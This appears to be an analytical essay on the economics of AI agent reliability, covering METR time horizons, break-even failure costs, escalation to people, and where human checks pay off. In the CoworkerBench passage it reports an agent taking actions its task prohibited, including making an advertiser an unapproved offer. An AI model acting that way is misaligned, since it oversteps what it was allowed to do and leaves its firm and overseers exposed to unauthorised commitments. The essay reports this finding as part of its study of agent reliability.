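In a reanalysis published in October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian also question whether equal proportional increases in the horizon mean equal progress. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

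The flat stretch is a problem for anyone hoping to gain nines by giving agents shorter tasks. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 80 percent of 30-minute tasks would complete 98.5 percent of 2-minute tasks, a gain of more than one nine. If the shorter tasks are nearly as difficult, most of that gain disappears. The finding applies to METR's tasks, and a firm that splits up its own project might see a different result.

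The human times are uncertain too. Experts estimated them for 29 percent of the tasks because METR lacked usable timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the trend is more certain than any particular model's horizon.

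### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a time horizon of 40 hours at 50 percent success, Ord's model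 gives horizons of 6 hours at 90 percent, 35 minutes at 99 percent and 3.5 minutes at 99.9 percent. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

Models did less well when the work required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement from a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it. The suite has only a few such tasks, so it offers little basis for predicting how quickly models will improve at them.

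Horizons also look much shorter on companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate 80 percent horizons on tasks inside the two companies. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, easily checked ones. With an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, Ord's model predicts 99 percent reliability only on tasks that take a person at most about 43 seconds.

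## What one more nine is worth on a single task

Whether 99 percent reliability is enough depends on what a failure costs. For an agent that runs unattended, the expected profit per task is

$$\text{profit} = pV - c - (1-p)L$$

where p is the agent's reliability, V is the value of a correctly completed task, c is the cost of running the agent, and L is the cost of failure. L covers only the loss that an uncaught failure causes beyond the value of the task left undone, such as the cost of repairing a database or compensating a customer. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, use nearly the same formula, but they split the running cost into time, including oversight, and the nuisance of switching between programs.

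### Break-even reliability

Setting the profit to zero gives the success rate above which running the agent pays:

$$p^{*} = \frac{c+L}{V+L}$$

Suppose a success is worth V = $20 and each attempt costs c = $1. If a failure does no further damage, the agent pays for itself above 5 percent reliability. If a failure causes a loss L of $50, break-even reliability is 72.9 percent, and if L is $1,000, it is 98.1 percent. The highest failure rate at which the firm breaks even is (V − c)/(V + L), the profit on a success divided by the difference in value between a success and a failure. Once L is much larger than V, every tenfold increase in L requires about one more nine to break even.

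Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that some tasks, where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify, need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. With V at $20 and c at $1, the break-even success rate is 98 percent when a failure costs $930, or about 46 times the value of the task.

Agents are well short of that on ordinary office work. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks in a simulated organization, the best agent, listed as Astra 6.2 max, solved 68.2 percent of tasks in a single run. At that rate, a $20 task is worth giving to an unattended agent only if a failure costs less than about $40. Some of the failures could easily cost more. Of the 94 tasks the agent attempted three times, it solved 32 in some runs but not others. On half of those 32, it did something the task prohibited during a failing run. In one case,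 it made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

A single job can also fail in several ways, each with its own cost. *CostNav* (2025) calculates break-even rates for a delivery robot that earns $3.49 a run. If only one kind of failure occurred, the robot would break even when it spoiled the food on 9.8 percent of runs, damaged property on 3.0 percent, or seriously injured a pedestrian on 0.12 percent. It therefore needs one nine against spoilage and nearly three against serious injuries. These limits are generous, because a robot that fails in several ways would have to meet a lower limit for each. The injury limit also implies a cost of only about $2,900 per serious injury. At $1 million per injury, the robot would break even at one injury in about 290,000 runs.

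#### Estimating the cost of failure

L is usually the hardest number to find. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) define the "price of error" as the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake. This price corresponds to V + L here. They suggest about $1 for a search on a shopping site and more than $100 for medical note-taking.

The estimate for medical diagnosis is based on malpractice lawsuits. It assumes that 1 percent of diagnoses are wrong, that one in 100,000 diagnoses leads to a lawsuit, that two-thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error, and that the average payout is $500,000. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so an error costs $333 on average. This figure covers a doctor's legal exposure and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

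### Diminishing returns and newly opened work

On tasks the agent already does, raising its reliability from p₁ to p₂ adds an expected (p₂ − p₁)(V + L) per task. The table shows this gain for a failure cost L of $50, and the largest failure cost at which the agent still breaks even, (pV − c)/(1 − p).

| Success rate | Profit per task at L = $50 | Gain from the latest nine | Largest L at break-even |
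|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $12.00 | – | $170 |
| 99% | $18.30 | $6.30 | $1,880 |
| 99.9% | $18.93 | $0.63 | $18,980 |
| 99.99% | $18.99 | $0.06 | $189,980 |

A perfect agent would earn $19 per task, so at 99.9 percent only 7 cents remain to be gained. The third nine adds little on the agent's existing work, but each nine also lets the firm use the agent where failures cost roughly ten times as much. On a task where a failure costs $1,000, an agent loses $83 at 90 percent reliability, earns $8.80 at 99 percent and earns $17.98 at 99.9 percent. The third nine is worth $9.18 there, more than 14 times its value on the $50 task.

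The same gains are the most a firm should be willing to spend on extra computing. If a failure costs $50, the firm could pay up to $6.30 more per task for an agent with a second nine. Zellinger and Thomson compared six leading models of the time on difficult math problems. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost 10 to 100 times as much per question but were the better choice once an error cost more than 20 cents (1 cent in the paper's summary). Redoing a five-minute task costs more than 20 cents at almost any wage.

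These calculations assume that the cost of each failure stays the same as failures become rarer. Kwa expects the remaining failures to be more complicated and take more human work to fix. If an agent fails half as often but each failure costs twice as much, the firm's expected loss from failures doesn't change.

### How much work each nine opens

The total value of a nine depends on how much work there is at each failure cost. Suppose two firms each have 1,000 tasks, all with V at $20 and c at $1, and each uses an agent only where it is profitable.

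| Cost of failure | Second nine adds, per task | Third nine adds, per task | Tasks at firm A | Tasks at firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $6.30 | $0.63 | 800 | 300 |
| $1,000 | $8.80 | $9.18 | 150 | 300 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $8.98 | 50 | 400 |

For firm A, the second nine is worth $6,360 and the third $2,330. For firm B, the second is worth $4,530 and the third $6,535, because the third nine lets the firm give agents 400 tasks that were too risky before. A fourth nine would be worth only about $3,900 to firm B, since it has no costlier tasks left to give them.

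Suppose a market has 1,000 tasks where a failure costs between $100 and $1,000, another 1,000 where it costs between $1,000 and $10,000, and so on for each tenfold band. Each further nine then adds about $19,000, the $19 margin on 1,000 tasks. In a second market, where the number of tasks halves from each band to the next, each nine is worth about half as much as the one before. If every nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy claims, a developer could keep adding nines profitably in the first market but would eventually have to stop in the second.

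Riskier work often pays better, which lowers the reliability it requires. If failure costs $10,000, a task worth $20 needs 99.8 percent reliability, while one worth $200 needs only 98.0 percent.

Nobody has measured how much work there is at each cost of failure, and current use of agents is a poor guide. Most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, which summarizes research by Anthropic. We would expect that whether there was a lot of riskier work waiting for better agents or only a little. Anthropic estimated that the value of a typical task in Claude Code, its coding agent, rose by about 25 percent between October 2025 and April 2026, but the estimate doesn't show whether greater reliability was the reason.

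### When the alternative is a person

So far the firm's only alternative has been to leave the task undone. If a person could do it instead, the agent has to beat that person's profit as well. Suppose the person errs at rate e and costs w per task. The agent is the better choice when

$$p > 1 - e - \frac{w-c}{V+L}$$

As L grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and the required reliability approaches 1 − e, the person's reliability. If the agent is cheaper than the person, the required reliability always stays below 1 − e.

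When a failure costs $50, the agent breaks even at 72.9 percent reliability, but it must exceed 86.1 percent to earn more than a person who costs $10 per task and makes a mistake on 1 percent of tasks. For work that a firm must do whatever it costs, such as payroll, the reliability needed to replace the person is 98.9 percent when a failure costs $10,000 and 98.99 percent when it costs $100,000. That threshold stays below 99 percent however much a failure costs, so the firm could replace the person without waiting for a third nine.

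Demand for extra nines can therefore stop at human level when a firm is deciding whether to replace a person. It may continue past that level for two reasons. First, at a failure cost of $10,000, going from 99 to 99.9 percent still saves $90 per task, so a firm choosing between two agents would pay a good deal more for the better one. Second, some work may go undone now because people make too many mistakes. The person in this example loses money on $20 tasks once a failure costs more than $980, while an agent with three nines could do them profitably until a failure costs $18,980.

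### Why people may ask more of machines

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds two considerations to a firm's choice between a person and an AI system: how visible an error is, and how far others hold the organization responsible for it. Both could make an AI system's mistake more expensive than the same mistake by a person. If the AI system's mistake costs the firm k times as much, then for large L the agent's failure rate has to fall to about e/k. If k is 10, the agent would need one more nine than the person has.

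A survey in one hospital department suggests a smaller gap. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) asked radiology staff in Copenhagen how often people and AI could acceptably be wrong when diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. On average, the 44 respondents would accept errors in 11.3 percent of cases from people and 6.8 percent from AI, a difference of about a fifth of a nine. The department's own algorithm exceeded the limit for AI, with a 13 percent error rate in an earlier test. Human readers in controlled studies were wrong 10 to 14 percent of the time.

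Specialists may compare AI with the best people in their field rather than the average. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists. Fifty-two percent said that AI used to support diagnosis should be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, but only 38 percent set that standard for AI used in melanoma screening by non-specialists.

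The British government's benchmark for automated vehicles is a "competent and careful human driver", which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Many people want more than that. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that 36.8 percent of 1,000 people surveyed in the UK would use a vehicle that met the benchmark, 56.5 percent would use one that was slightly safer, and only 3.7 percent would use one that was slightly less safe. Drivers' opinions of themselves may partly explain this. *Safer than the average human* found that most drivers consider themselves better than average and want a self-driving car to be safer than they think they are.

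Some reasons for holding AI to a stricter standard are sound. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI that did. Most felt that people naturally make mistakes and technology shouldn't, but two pointed out that an AI's errors would be systematic. One radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day, while a fault in a widely used system could repeat the same miss at every hospital that uses it. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore carry very different risks of disaster.

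People also judge failures one at a time. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that after each dramatic crash, the public will ask whether a human driver would have done better. An automated car could crash less often than human drivers do and still lose public support if a human would easily have avoided its crashes. Similarly, earlier research cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people rated a model as less accurate when it failed on tasks described as easy.

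Most of this evidence is what people say they would accept, which may differ from what they buy. The required standard can also be lower where the need is greater. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI does not necessarily have to make fewer errors than people if it keeps to reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments. When no radiologist is available, the alternative may be a long wait or no reading at all.

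### When to hand a case to a person

A firm doesn't have to choose between the agent and a person for a whole line of work. It can decide case by case, and escalate whenever the expected loss from letting the agent act exceeds the cost of a person's time, h:

$$(1-p)L > h \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p < 1-\frac{h}{L}$$

Here p is the agent's chance of getting this particular case right. If a person's time costs $10, the firm should escalate when p is below 80 percent for a failure that costs $50, below 99 percent for one that costs $1,000, and below 99.9 percent for one that costs $10,000. If a failure also loses the value of the task, V + L should replace L, which matters only when L is small. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces this idea to Chow's rule of 1970, under which a classifier declines to answer unless it is confident enough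 to justify the risk of an error.

The simple rule assumes that the person is always right. If the person errs at rate e, the threshold falls to 1 − e − h/L. For someone who is wrong 1 percent of the time, the threshold at a failure cost of $10,000 drops from 99.9 to 98.9 percent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same result for a small model that can pass its work to a stronger one. Escalating a case has no benefit if the agent is more likely to get it right than whoever would receive it, however costly a failure would be.

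Escalation can make an agent with only one nine profitable. Suppose an agent costs $1 per task and succeeds on 90 percent of tasks, where a success is worth $20 and a failure costs $500. Unattended, it loses $33 per task. But suppose it can identify four-fifths of the tasks on which it has a 99.9 percent chance of success, and has about a 50 percent chance on the rest. If the firm escalates the rest to a person who costs $10 per task and errs 1 percent of the time, it earns an average of $15.54 per task, compared with $4.80 if the person did every task without the agent. If the agent instead had a 90 percent chance on every task, the firm would have to escalate all of them, and the agent would save nothing.

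#### How well models apply the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight language models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment is toxic. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for similar cases, then asked it to carry out its decision or escalate. They then estimated the rule accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

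These thresholds ranged from 53 percent to over 100 percent, and a model's size or family did not predict them. GPT-5-mini had the lowest, which would make sense only if an error cost about twice as much as a person's time. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91 percent, which would make sense only if an error cost about 11 times as much. A firm that replaced one with the other could see many more errors or many more escalations even if its own costs stayed the same.

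Models chose better when told what errors cost, especially if they could reason first. When errors cost four times as much as escalation, giving GPT-5-mini both the costs and room to reason raised its share of correct choices from 64.7 to 87.1 percent. After further training, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, made the correct choice essentially every time if told how accurate the prediction was. Without that information, its score fell to about 84 percent. When the eight original models had to judge their own accuracy, they were overconfident in 66 percent of comparisons.

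The choice of threshold also matters in longer workflows. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) simulated an agent on a multinational company's purchasing records. The agent either took the most common next step from past cases or asked a human for help. At the strictest of three settings, it asked for help 3.02 times per case, and 55.6 percent of cases finished without an uncaught error. At the loosest, it asked 1.90 times per case, and 45.2 percent finished without one. The loosest setting saves 1.12 requests per case but leaves uncaught errors in about 10 more cases out of every 100, so it pays only if a case with an uncaught error costs less than about 11 times as much as a request. The agent was very simple, and the study counted any departure from what the company had done as an error, so a modern agent might face a better tradeoff.

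## Why gains come in jumps when people check linked steps

A firm that uses an agent for a long task can have a person check every step, check only the finished product, or check nothing. The cheapest arrangement changes at a few levels of reliability, and the value of making the agent still more reliable jumps at each one.

### Where to put the checks

Suppose a task has five steps in a row. Running the agent costs $0.20 per step, and each check costs $5 of a person's time, whether it covers one step or all five. A check always catches a failure, and the agent then redoes the work that the check covered until it passes. If the agent gets each step right with probability q, independently of other steps and earlier attempts, then k steps followed by one check cost on average

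$$\frac{0.20k+5}{q^k}$$

because each attempt costs 0.20k + 5 dollars and the agent needs 1/qᵏ attempts on average. Checking every step therefore costs 26/q dollars in total, and a single check at the end costs 6/q⁵. The single check is cheaper once q⁴ exceeds 6/26, which happens when each step succeeds about 69 percent of the time.

If nobody checks the work, the agent runs once, for $1. Suppose an uncaught failure costs $100, counting both the damage and the value of the lost work. The expected cost is then 1 + 100(1 − q⁵) dollars, where q is each step's chance of success. Skipping the final check is cheaper when q is above about 98.9 percent.

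| Success rate per step | Check every step | Check after steps 3 and 5 | Check at the end | No check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $37.14 | $27.35 | $35.70 | $84.19 |
| 80% | $32.50 | $19.38 | $18.31 | $68.23 |
| 90% | $28.89 | $14.35 | $10.16 | $41.95 |
| 99% | $26.26 | $11.28 | $6.31 | $5.90 |
| 99.9% | $26.03 | $11.03 | $6.03 | $1.50 |

When each step has a 70 percent success rate, two checks are cheaper than one or five. If the firm considers every way of dividing up the five steps, it should use five checks when the success rate per step is below 52 percent, three up to 64 percent, two up to 78 percent, one up to 98.9 percent, and none above that.

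The return on further improvement rises suddenly at these points, without a sudden drop in the firm's total cost. Just below 98.9 percent, another tenth of a percentage point of reliability per step saves about 3 cents per task, because it only avoids some retries. Just above that level, the same improvement saves about 48 cents, because each failure it prevents would have cost $100. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent per step saves $4.40 for a firm that has stopped checking, but only 28 cents for one that keeps the final check. A firm that must keep a person in the process, perhaps because a regulator requires it, therefore has much less reason to pay for the third nine.

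These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions:

- **Cost of failure.** If an uncaught failure costs $1,000, dropping the check pays only above about 99.9 percent per step.
- **Perfect checks.** If the reviewer catches only half of the failures, the check is worth less, and dropping it pays from 97.6 percent.
- **A fixed price per check.** If reviewing all five steps together costs $15, a single check beats five separate ones only above 89 percent. If it costs $25, as much as five separate checks, it never does.
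- **Independent errors.** A person has to take over any task that the agent fails every time. If errors at different steps tend to occur in the same tasks, more chains succeed than q⁵ implies, which favors fewer checks.

### How a chain changes which steps AI should do

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study the same choice for any sequence of steps. They call a run of AI steps with one check at the end an "AI chain". A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it as part of a chain, which may be only one step long. The firm minimizes human time, and running the AI costs nothing. If a chain runs from step ℓ to step r, checking one attempt takes time tᵣ, and AI succeeds at step i with probability qᵢ, the expected human time is

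$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell \, q_{\ell+1}\cdots q_r}$$

The time per check depends only on the last step, so adding a step to the chain makes each attempt more likely to fail but doesn't make the check any longer.

It can therefore pay to give AI a step that a person does better. In one of the paper's examples, a workflow has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
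|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

When each step is judged separately, the first two are quicker by hand and only the third is worth giving to AI, for a total time of 35.4 units. But if AI does all three and a person checks only the last, each attempt takes 4 units of human time and succeeds 26 percent of the time, so the total is 15.6. AI does the middle step even though it fails there 70 percent of the time, because doing that step by hand would separate it from the first step, which would then also go back to being done slowly by hand.

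The order of the steps matters too. Another example has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the work takes 28 units of time. If the two easy steps are next to each other, one check can cover both, and the total falls to about 24. Counting the steps AI could do would not distinguish the two cases.

In a third example, the returns to better AI jump. The task has one easy step and one hard one, and AI quality is measured by the success rate on the easy step. Below 50 percent, the firm uses no AI. Between 50 and about 92 percent, it uses AI only for the easy step, and each improvement saves a little less than the last. Above about 92 percent, it chains the two steps together, and the value of a small further improvement rises almost thirtyfold. Demirer and colleagues connect this pattern to steam power,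 electricity and computers, which brought slow gains at first and had their full effect only after firms reorganized production around them.

A person always checks the end of the chain in this model, so the model can explain why firms use fewer checks as AI improves but not why they would stop checking altogether. The jump at 98.9 percent in the five-step example comes from adding the option of no checks, which the model leaves out.

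### Whether AI is used in runs of steps

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model. Their main dataset is O*NET, a US government database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. They counted a task as done by AI if it appeared in Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models. To identify which tasks AI could speed up, they used earlier human ratings. O*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, so they used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in sequence.

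They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps themselves. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups. The researchers labeled these steps by matching them to similar O*NET tasks. This lost much of the information, and only 4 percent of the steps counted as done by AI, compared with 13 percent in O*NET.

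The first prediction is that AI steps come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both are longer than the researchers found in 1,000 random shuffles of the data, but most AI use still consists of single steps.

The second prediction is that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps next to it. The researchers compared 10,708 O*NET tasks with similar tasks in other occupations. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task when it also did the one immediately before or after. The difference shrank to 4 to 6 points when they compared tasks within the same occupation family or type of activity. In these narrower comparisons, whether AI did tasks two places away made no detectable difference.

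The third prediction is that AI does less of the work when the steps it could do are scattered. In the business processes, when scatter was one standard deviation higher, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. Among O*NET occupations, the estimates ranged from −0.01 to −0.09 and could easily be due to chance.

In a February draft, Demirer and colleagues had also reported a clear effect of scatter in O*NET. But they used a broad definition of the tasks AI could do when measuring scatter, and a narrow one when controlling for how much of the job AI could do, so the result may have partly reflected the amount of suitable work rather than its order. In the October version, they use the broad definition for both and find the effect only in the business processes. They suggest this is because people recorded the order of tasks in those processes, while a language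 model had to guess it for O*NET.

None of these tests measures checking directly, so they only indirectly support the idea that firms form chains to save on checking. People may use AI for neighboring tasks because the tasks involve the same documents, or because they already have the program open. The paper describes the results as associations and doesn't claim that one AI step causes the next.

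### When the worker decides how hard to check

So far, the firm has decided where the checks go, and every check has been thorough. In many workplaces, the person who does the checking also decides how much effort to put into it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses both the probability d of giving a task to AI and the effort s to spend checking the result. Greater effort catches a larger share φ(s) of AI errors, with diminishing returns, and the worker redoes the task after catching one. If the worker alone succeeds with probability p_w and AI alone with probability p_a, the task succeeds with probability

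$$p(d,s)=(1-d)\,p_w+d\,p_a+d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

The worker gains from success and loses from failure, and both doing the task and checking it take effort. The worker's payoff is linear in d, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. A tiny change in the worker's ability or the AI's can switch the best choice from one to the other.

#### How better AI can produce worse work

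In the paper's main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure is worth −6, so each percentage point of success is worth 0.14. Delegating without checking lowers the success rate by 10 points, which loses the worker 1.4. A worker who is bad at checking will therefore delegate everything if doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 in effort, and nothing if it takes less.

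If it takes 1, the worker does the task by hand. If AI improves to 70 percent, delegating loses only 0.7, so the worker hands over every task unchecked. The success rate then falls from 75 to 70 percent, even though the AI is better and the worker has chosen sensibly. The employer is worse off because it has more at stake than the worker. At the paper's values, the worker's output drops in value to the employer from 7.2 to 6.2, below the 6.4 the employer requires.

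Better checking can also lower the success rate. Suppose AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and doing the task by hand takes 1.25 units of effort. As the worker's checking skill improves, delegating with checks eventually becomes the better option for the worker. At that point the worker catches only about 22 percent of AI errors, so the success rate falls from 75 to 71 percent.

#### The switch from checked to unchecked work

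In this model, workers switch suddenly between doing the work by hand and delegating it. Once they delegate, they gradually check less as AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find. For example, suppose a worker is fairly good at checking, and doing the task by hand takes an effort of 3. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, this worker's checking effort would be 0.65 when AI succeeds 65 percent of the time, 0.37 at 80 percent, 0.11 at 90 percent, and zero at about 93 percent and above.

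This switch is also sudden if starting a check takes a fixed amount of effort. Suppose the worker must spend 0.1 in effort opening the file and recalling the case before checking. The worker stops checking when AI reaches 86 percent, and effort drops from 0.22 straight to zero. The $5 check in the five-step example is an extreme version of this because its whole cost is fixed, so the firm must either pay all of it or skip the check.

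An employer could therefore believe its workers are checking the AI's work after they have in effect stopped. This can happen even without lapses in attention, which are a separate problem. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checks the employer can observe makes checked delegation more common, and that workers check less when they overestimate the AI. They also find that the switch from manual work to delegation becomes gradual if each additional bit of delegation costs more than the last. How sudden the switch is therefore depends partly on how the model represents delegation.

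The paper illustrates the model with data on one clinician from a set who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Working alone, this clinician agreed with expert diagnoses on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. AI alone did so in 14 cases. With AI, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. By the model's estimate, the clinician caught only 9 percent of the AI's errors. But the results differ by only one to three cases, and the paper does not present the exercise as a test of its theory.

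### When the qualities of tasks multiply

In a chain with a final check, a failed step costs a retry. In other work, nobody catches the weak step, and it lowers the value of the finished product. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simplified form, a product that would be worth B if made perfectly, and that takes n tasks of quality q₁ to qₙ, is worth

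$$Y = B\,q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

Quality here can mean the probability that a task succeeds, as in the step formula, or the share of the product's value that remains when the task is done imperfectly. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's point that making any one link more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

Suppose a product worth $1,000 takes five tasks. Raising the quality of one task from 90 to 99 percent adds $59 if the other four are at 90 percent, and $86 if they are already at 99 percent.

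#### Adopting several machines at once

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Automating one task therefore changes what the firm would gain from automating another, and the firm may do best to automate several together.

For example, suppose a product takes three tasks to make and is worth $100 if perfect. A worker who does all three tasks reaches 70 percent quality on each. A worker who does two reaches 75 percent on each, and one who does a single task reaches 100 percent. A machine can do either of two tasks at 70 percent quality, and each machine costs $6 per product.

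| Machines | Value of the product | Value after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70³ × $100 = $34.30 | $34.30 |
| 1 | 0.70 × 0.75² × $100 = $39.38 | $33.38 |
| 2 | 0.70² × 1.00 × $100 = $49.00 | $37.00 |

The firm gains from using two machines but not from using just one. If machine quality had risen gradually from a low level, the firm would have gone straight from no machines to two when quality passed about 68 percent. The machines are no better than the rushed worker, and the whole gain comes from what the worker does with the extra time.

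A field experiment with supermarket cashiers supports this part of the theory. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports that cashiers who scanned purchases faster took longer to collect payment. The researchers rotated cashiers between the usual job and a partly automated one, and cashiers put more effort into the remaining task when part of the job was automated.

How much time automation frees depends on which cases workers still have to handle. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) notes that a high success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining ones take more work than average. If AI handles 90 percent of a firm's cases, but the other 10 percent take up 40 percent of its workers' time, AI frees at most 60 percent of that time.

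#### Pay for the remaining tasks

Partial automation can also raise workers' pay, according to Gans and Goldfarb, because better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. In the three-task example with two machines, raising the worker's quality by 10 percentage points adds $4.90 to the product's value when the machines' quality is 70 percent, and $8.10 when it is 90 percent. An employer would therefore have reason to pay more for a careful worker, but only while the worker still has a task that the machines can't do as cheaply.

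Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace. Those measures add up the risk to each task separately, but one task that machines can't do may protect a job even if they could do most of the others.

A single task can also delay automation for a long time. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies how the American telephone company AT&T replaced its operators with automatic switching. Connecting calls was tied to many other parts of the business, so the company could not simply replace operators with machines. Automatic switching was initially profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew.

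### Telling the models apart

The two models differ on how much harm an unreliable step does. In the chain model, using AI for a step can be profitable even if it fails 70 percent of the time, because a person catches the failure and another attempt is cheap. In O-ring production, a step done at 30 percent quality destroys most of the product's value. Each model may fit different work. Software with good automated tests resembles a chain, while a live negotiation, which nobody can rerun, is closer to O-ring production. A firm could find out which model fits its work by recording how often its reviewers catch a bad step and how much redoing the work costs.

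The models also differ on which tasks firms will automate together. In Demirer and colleagues' model, firms automate consecutive tasks, since one check can cover them. In Gans and Goldfarb's, firms automate tasks that take up the same worker's time, wherever they come in the sequence. The O*NET results slightly support the first view. Each sequence covers a single occupation, so if freeing a worker's time explained the association, it should extend across the whole list of tasks, but it disappears two places away. However, neighboring tasks also tend to be similar, which could produce the same pattern.

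A firm could test the two explanations by assigning AI one randomly chosen step of a process in some of its teams. If the chain model is right, those teams should start using AI for the steps just before and after, even when other workers do those steps. If freed time matters more, AI use should spread to the same worker's other tasks, and the quality of the work still done by hand should rise, whereas the chain model assumes it stays the same.

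To test how checking changes as agents improve, an employer could also plant known errors in an agent's output at different rates and measure how many its reviewers catch and how long they spend checking. If Huang and colleagues are right, reviewers will put less effort into each check as errors become rarer. In the chain model, the firm instead uses fewer checks, each as thorough as before.

The models also leave open whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Demirer and colleagues find that AI reduces the skill each task requires, which makes it cheaper to combine tasks in one job, but may also make work easier to hand over, which favors splitting tasks between jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* proposes, more specifically, that a machine tends to split a job if standardized interfaces make its output easy for others to use, and tends to widen the job if its operator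 needs to know the background to the work. Firms could test this by comparing agents that return a completed form with agents that need someone to explain each case.

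## What it costs to gain a nine and to prove it

Karpathy offered no measurements for his claim that each nine takes the same amount of work. In *The Technium*, the writer Kevin Kelly attributes the same rule to "workplace folklore". By contrast, Google's engineers write in *Embracing Risk* that one increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before, but they don't define an increment or give any data.

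If the first nine costs $10,000 and each later nine costs the same, four nines cost $40,000 in total. If each nine instead costs 100 times as much as the last, the total is about $10 billion.

### Error budgets

Google decides how much reliability is worth paying for and improves it only that far. In its example, a service earns $1 million and every request has equal value. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent reliability is worth $900, so the company should do it only if it costs less than that. The next nine would be worth $90, and users may not notice it because their internet connections fail on 0.01 to 1 percent of requests.

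A team's reliability target sets its error budget, which is the share of requests that may fail. A service that promises 99.999 percent success over a quarter has a budget of 0.001 percent of that quarter's requests. A fault that makes 0.0002 percent of them fail uses up a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new features while any budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop and engineers work on reliability instead.

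A firm could run an agent the same way. With a 99 percent target and 10,000 refunds a month, it has a budget of 100 bad refunds. If the agent makes only 60, the firm could use the other 40 to try a cheaper model or give the agent harder cases.

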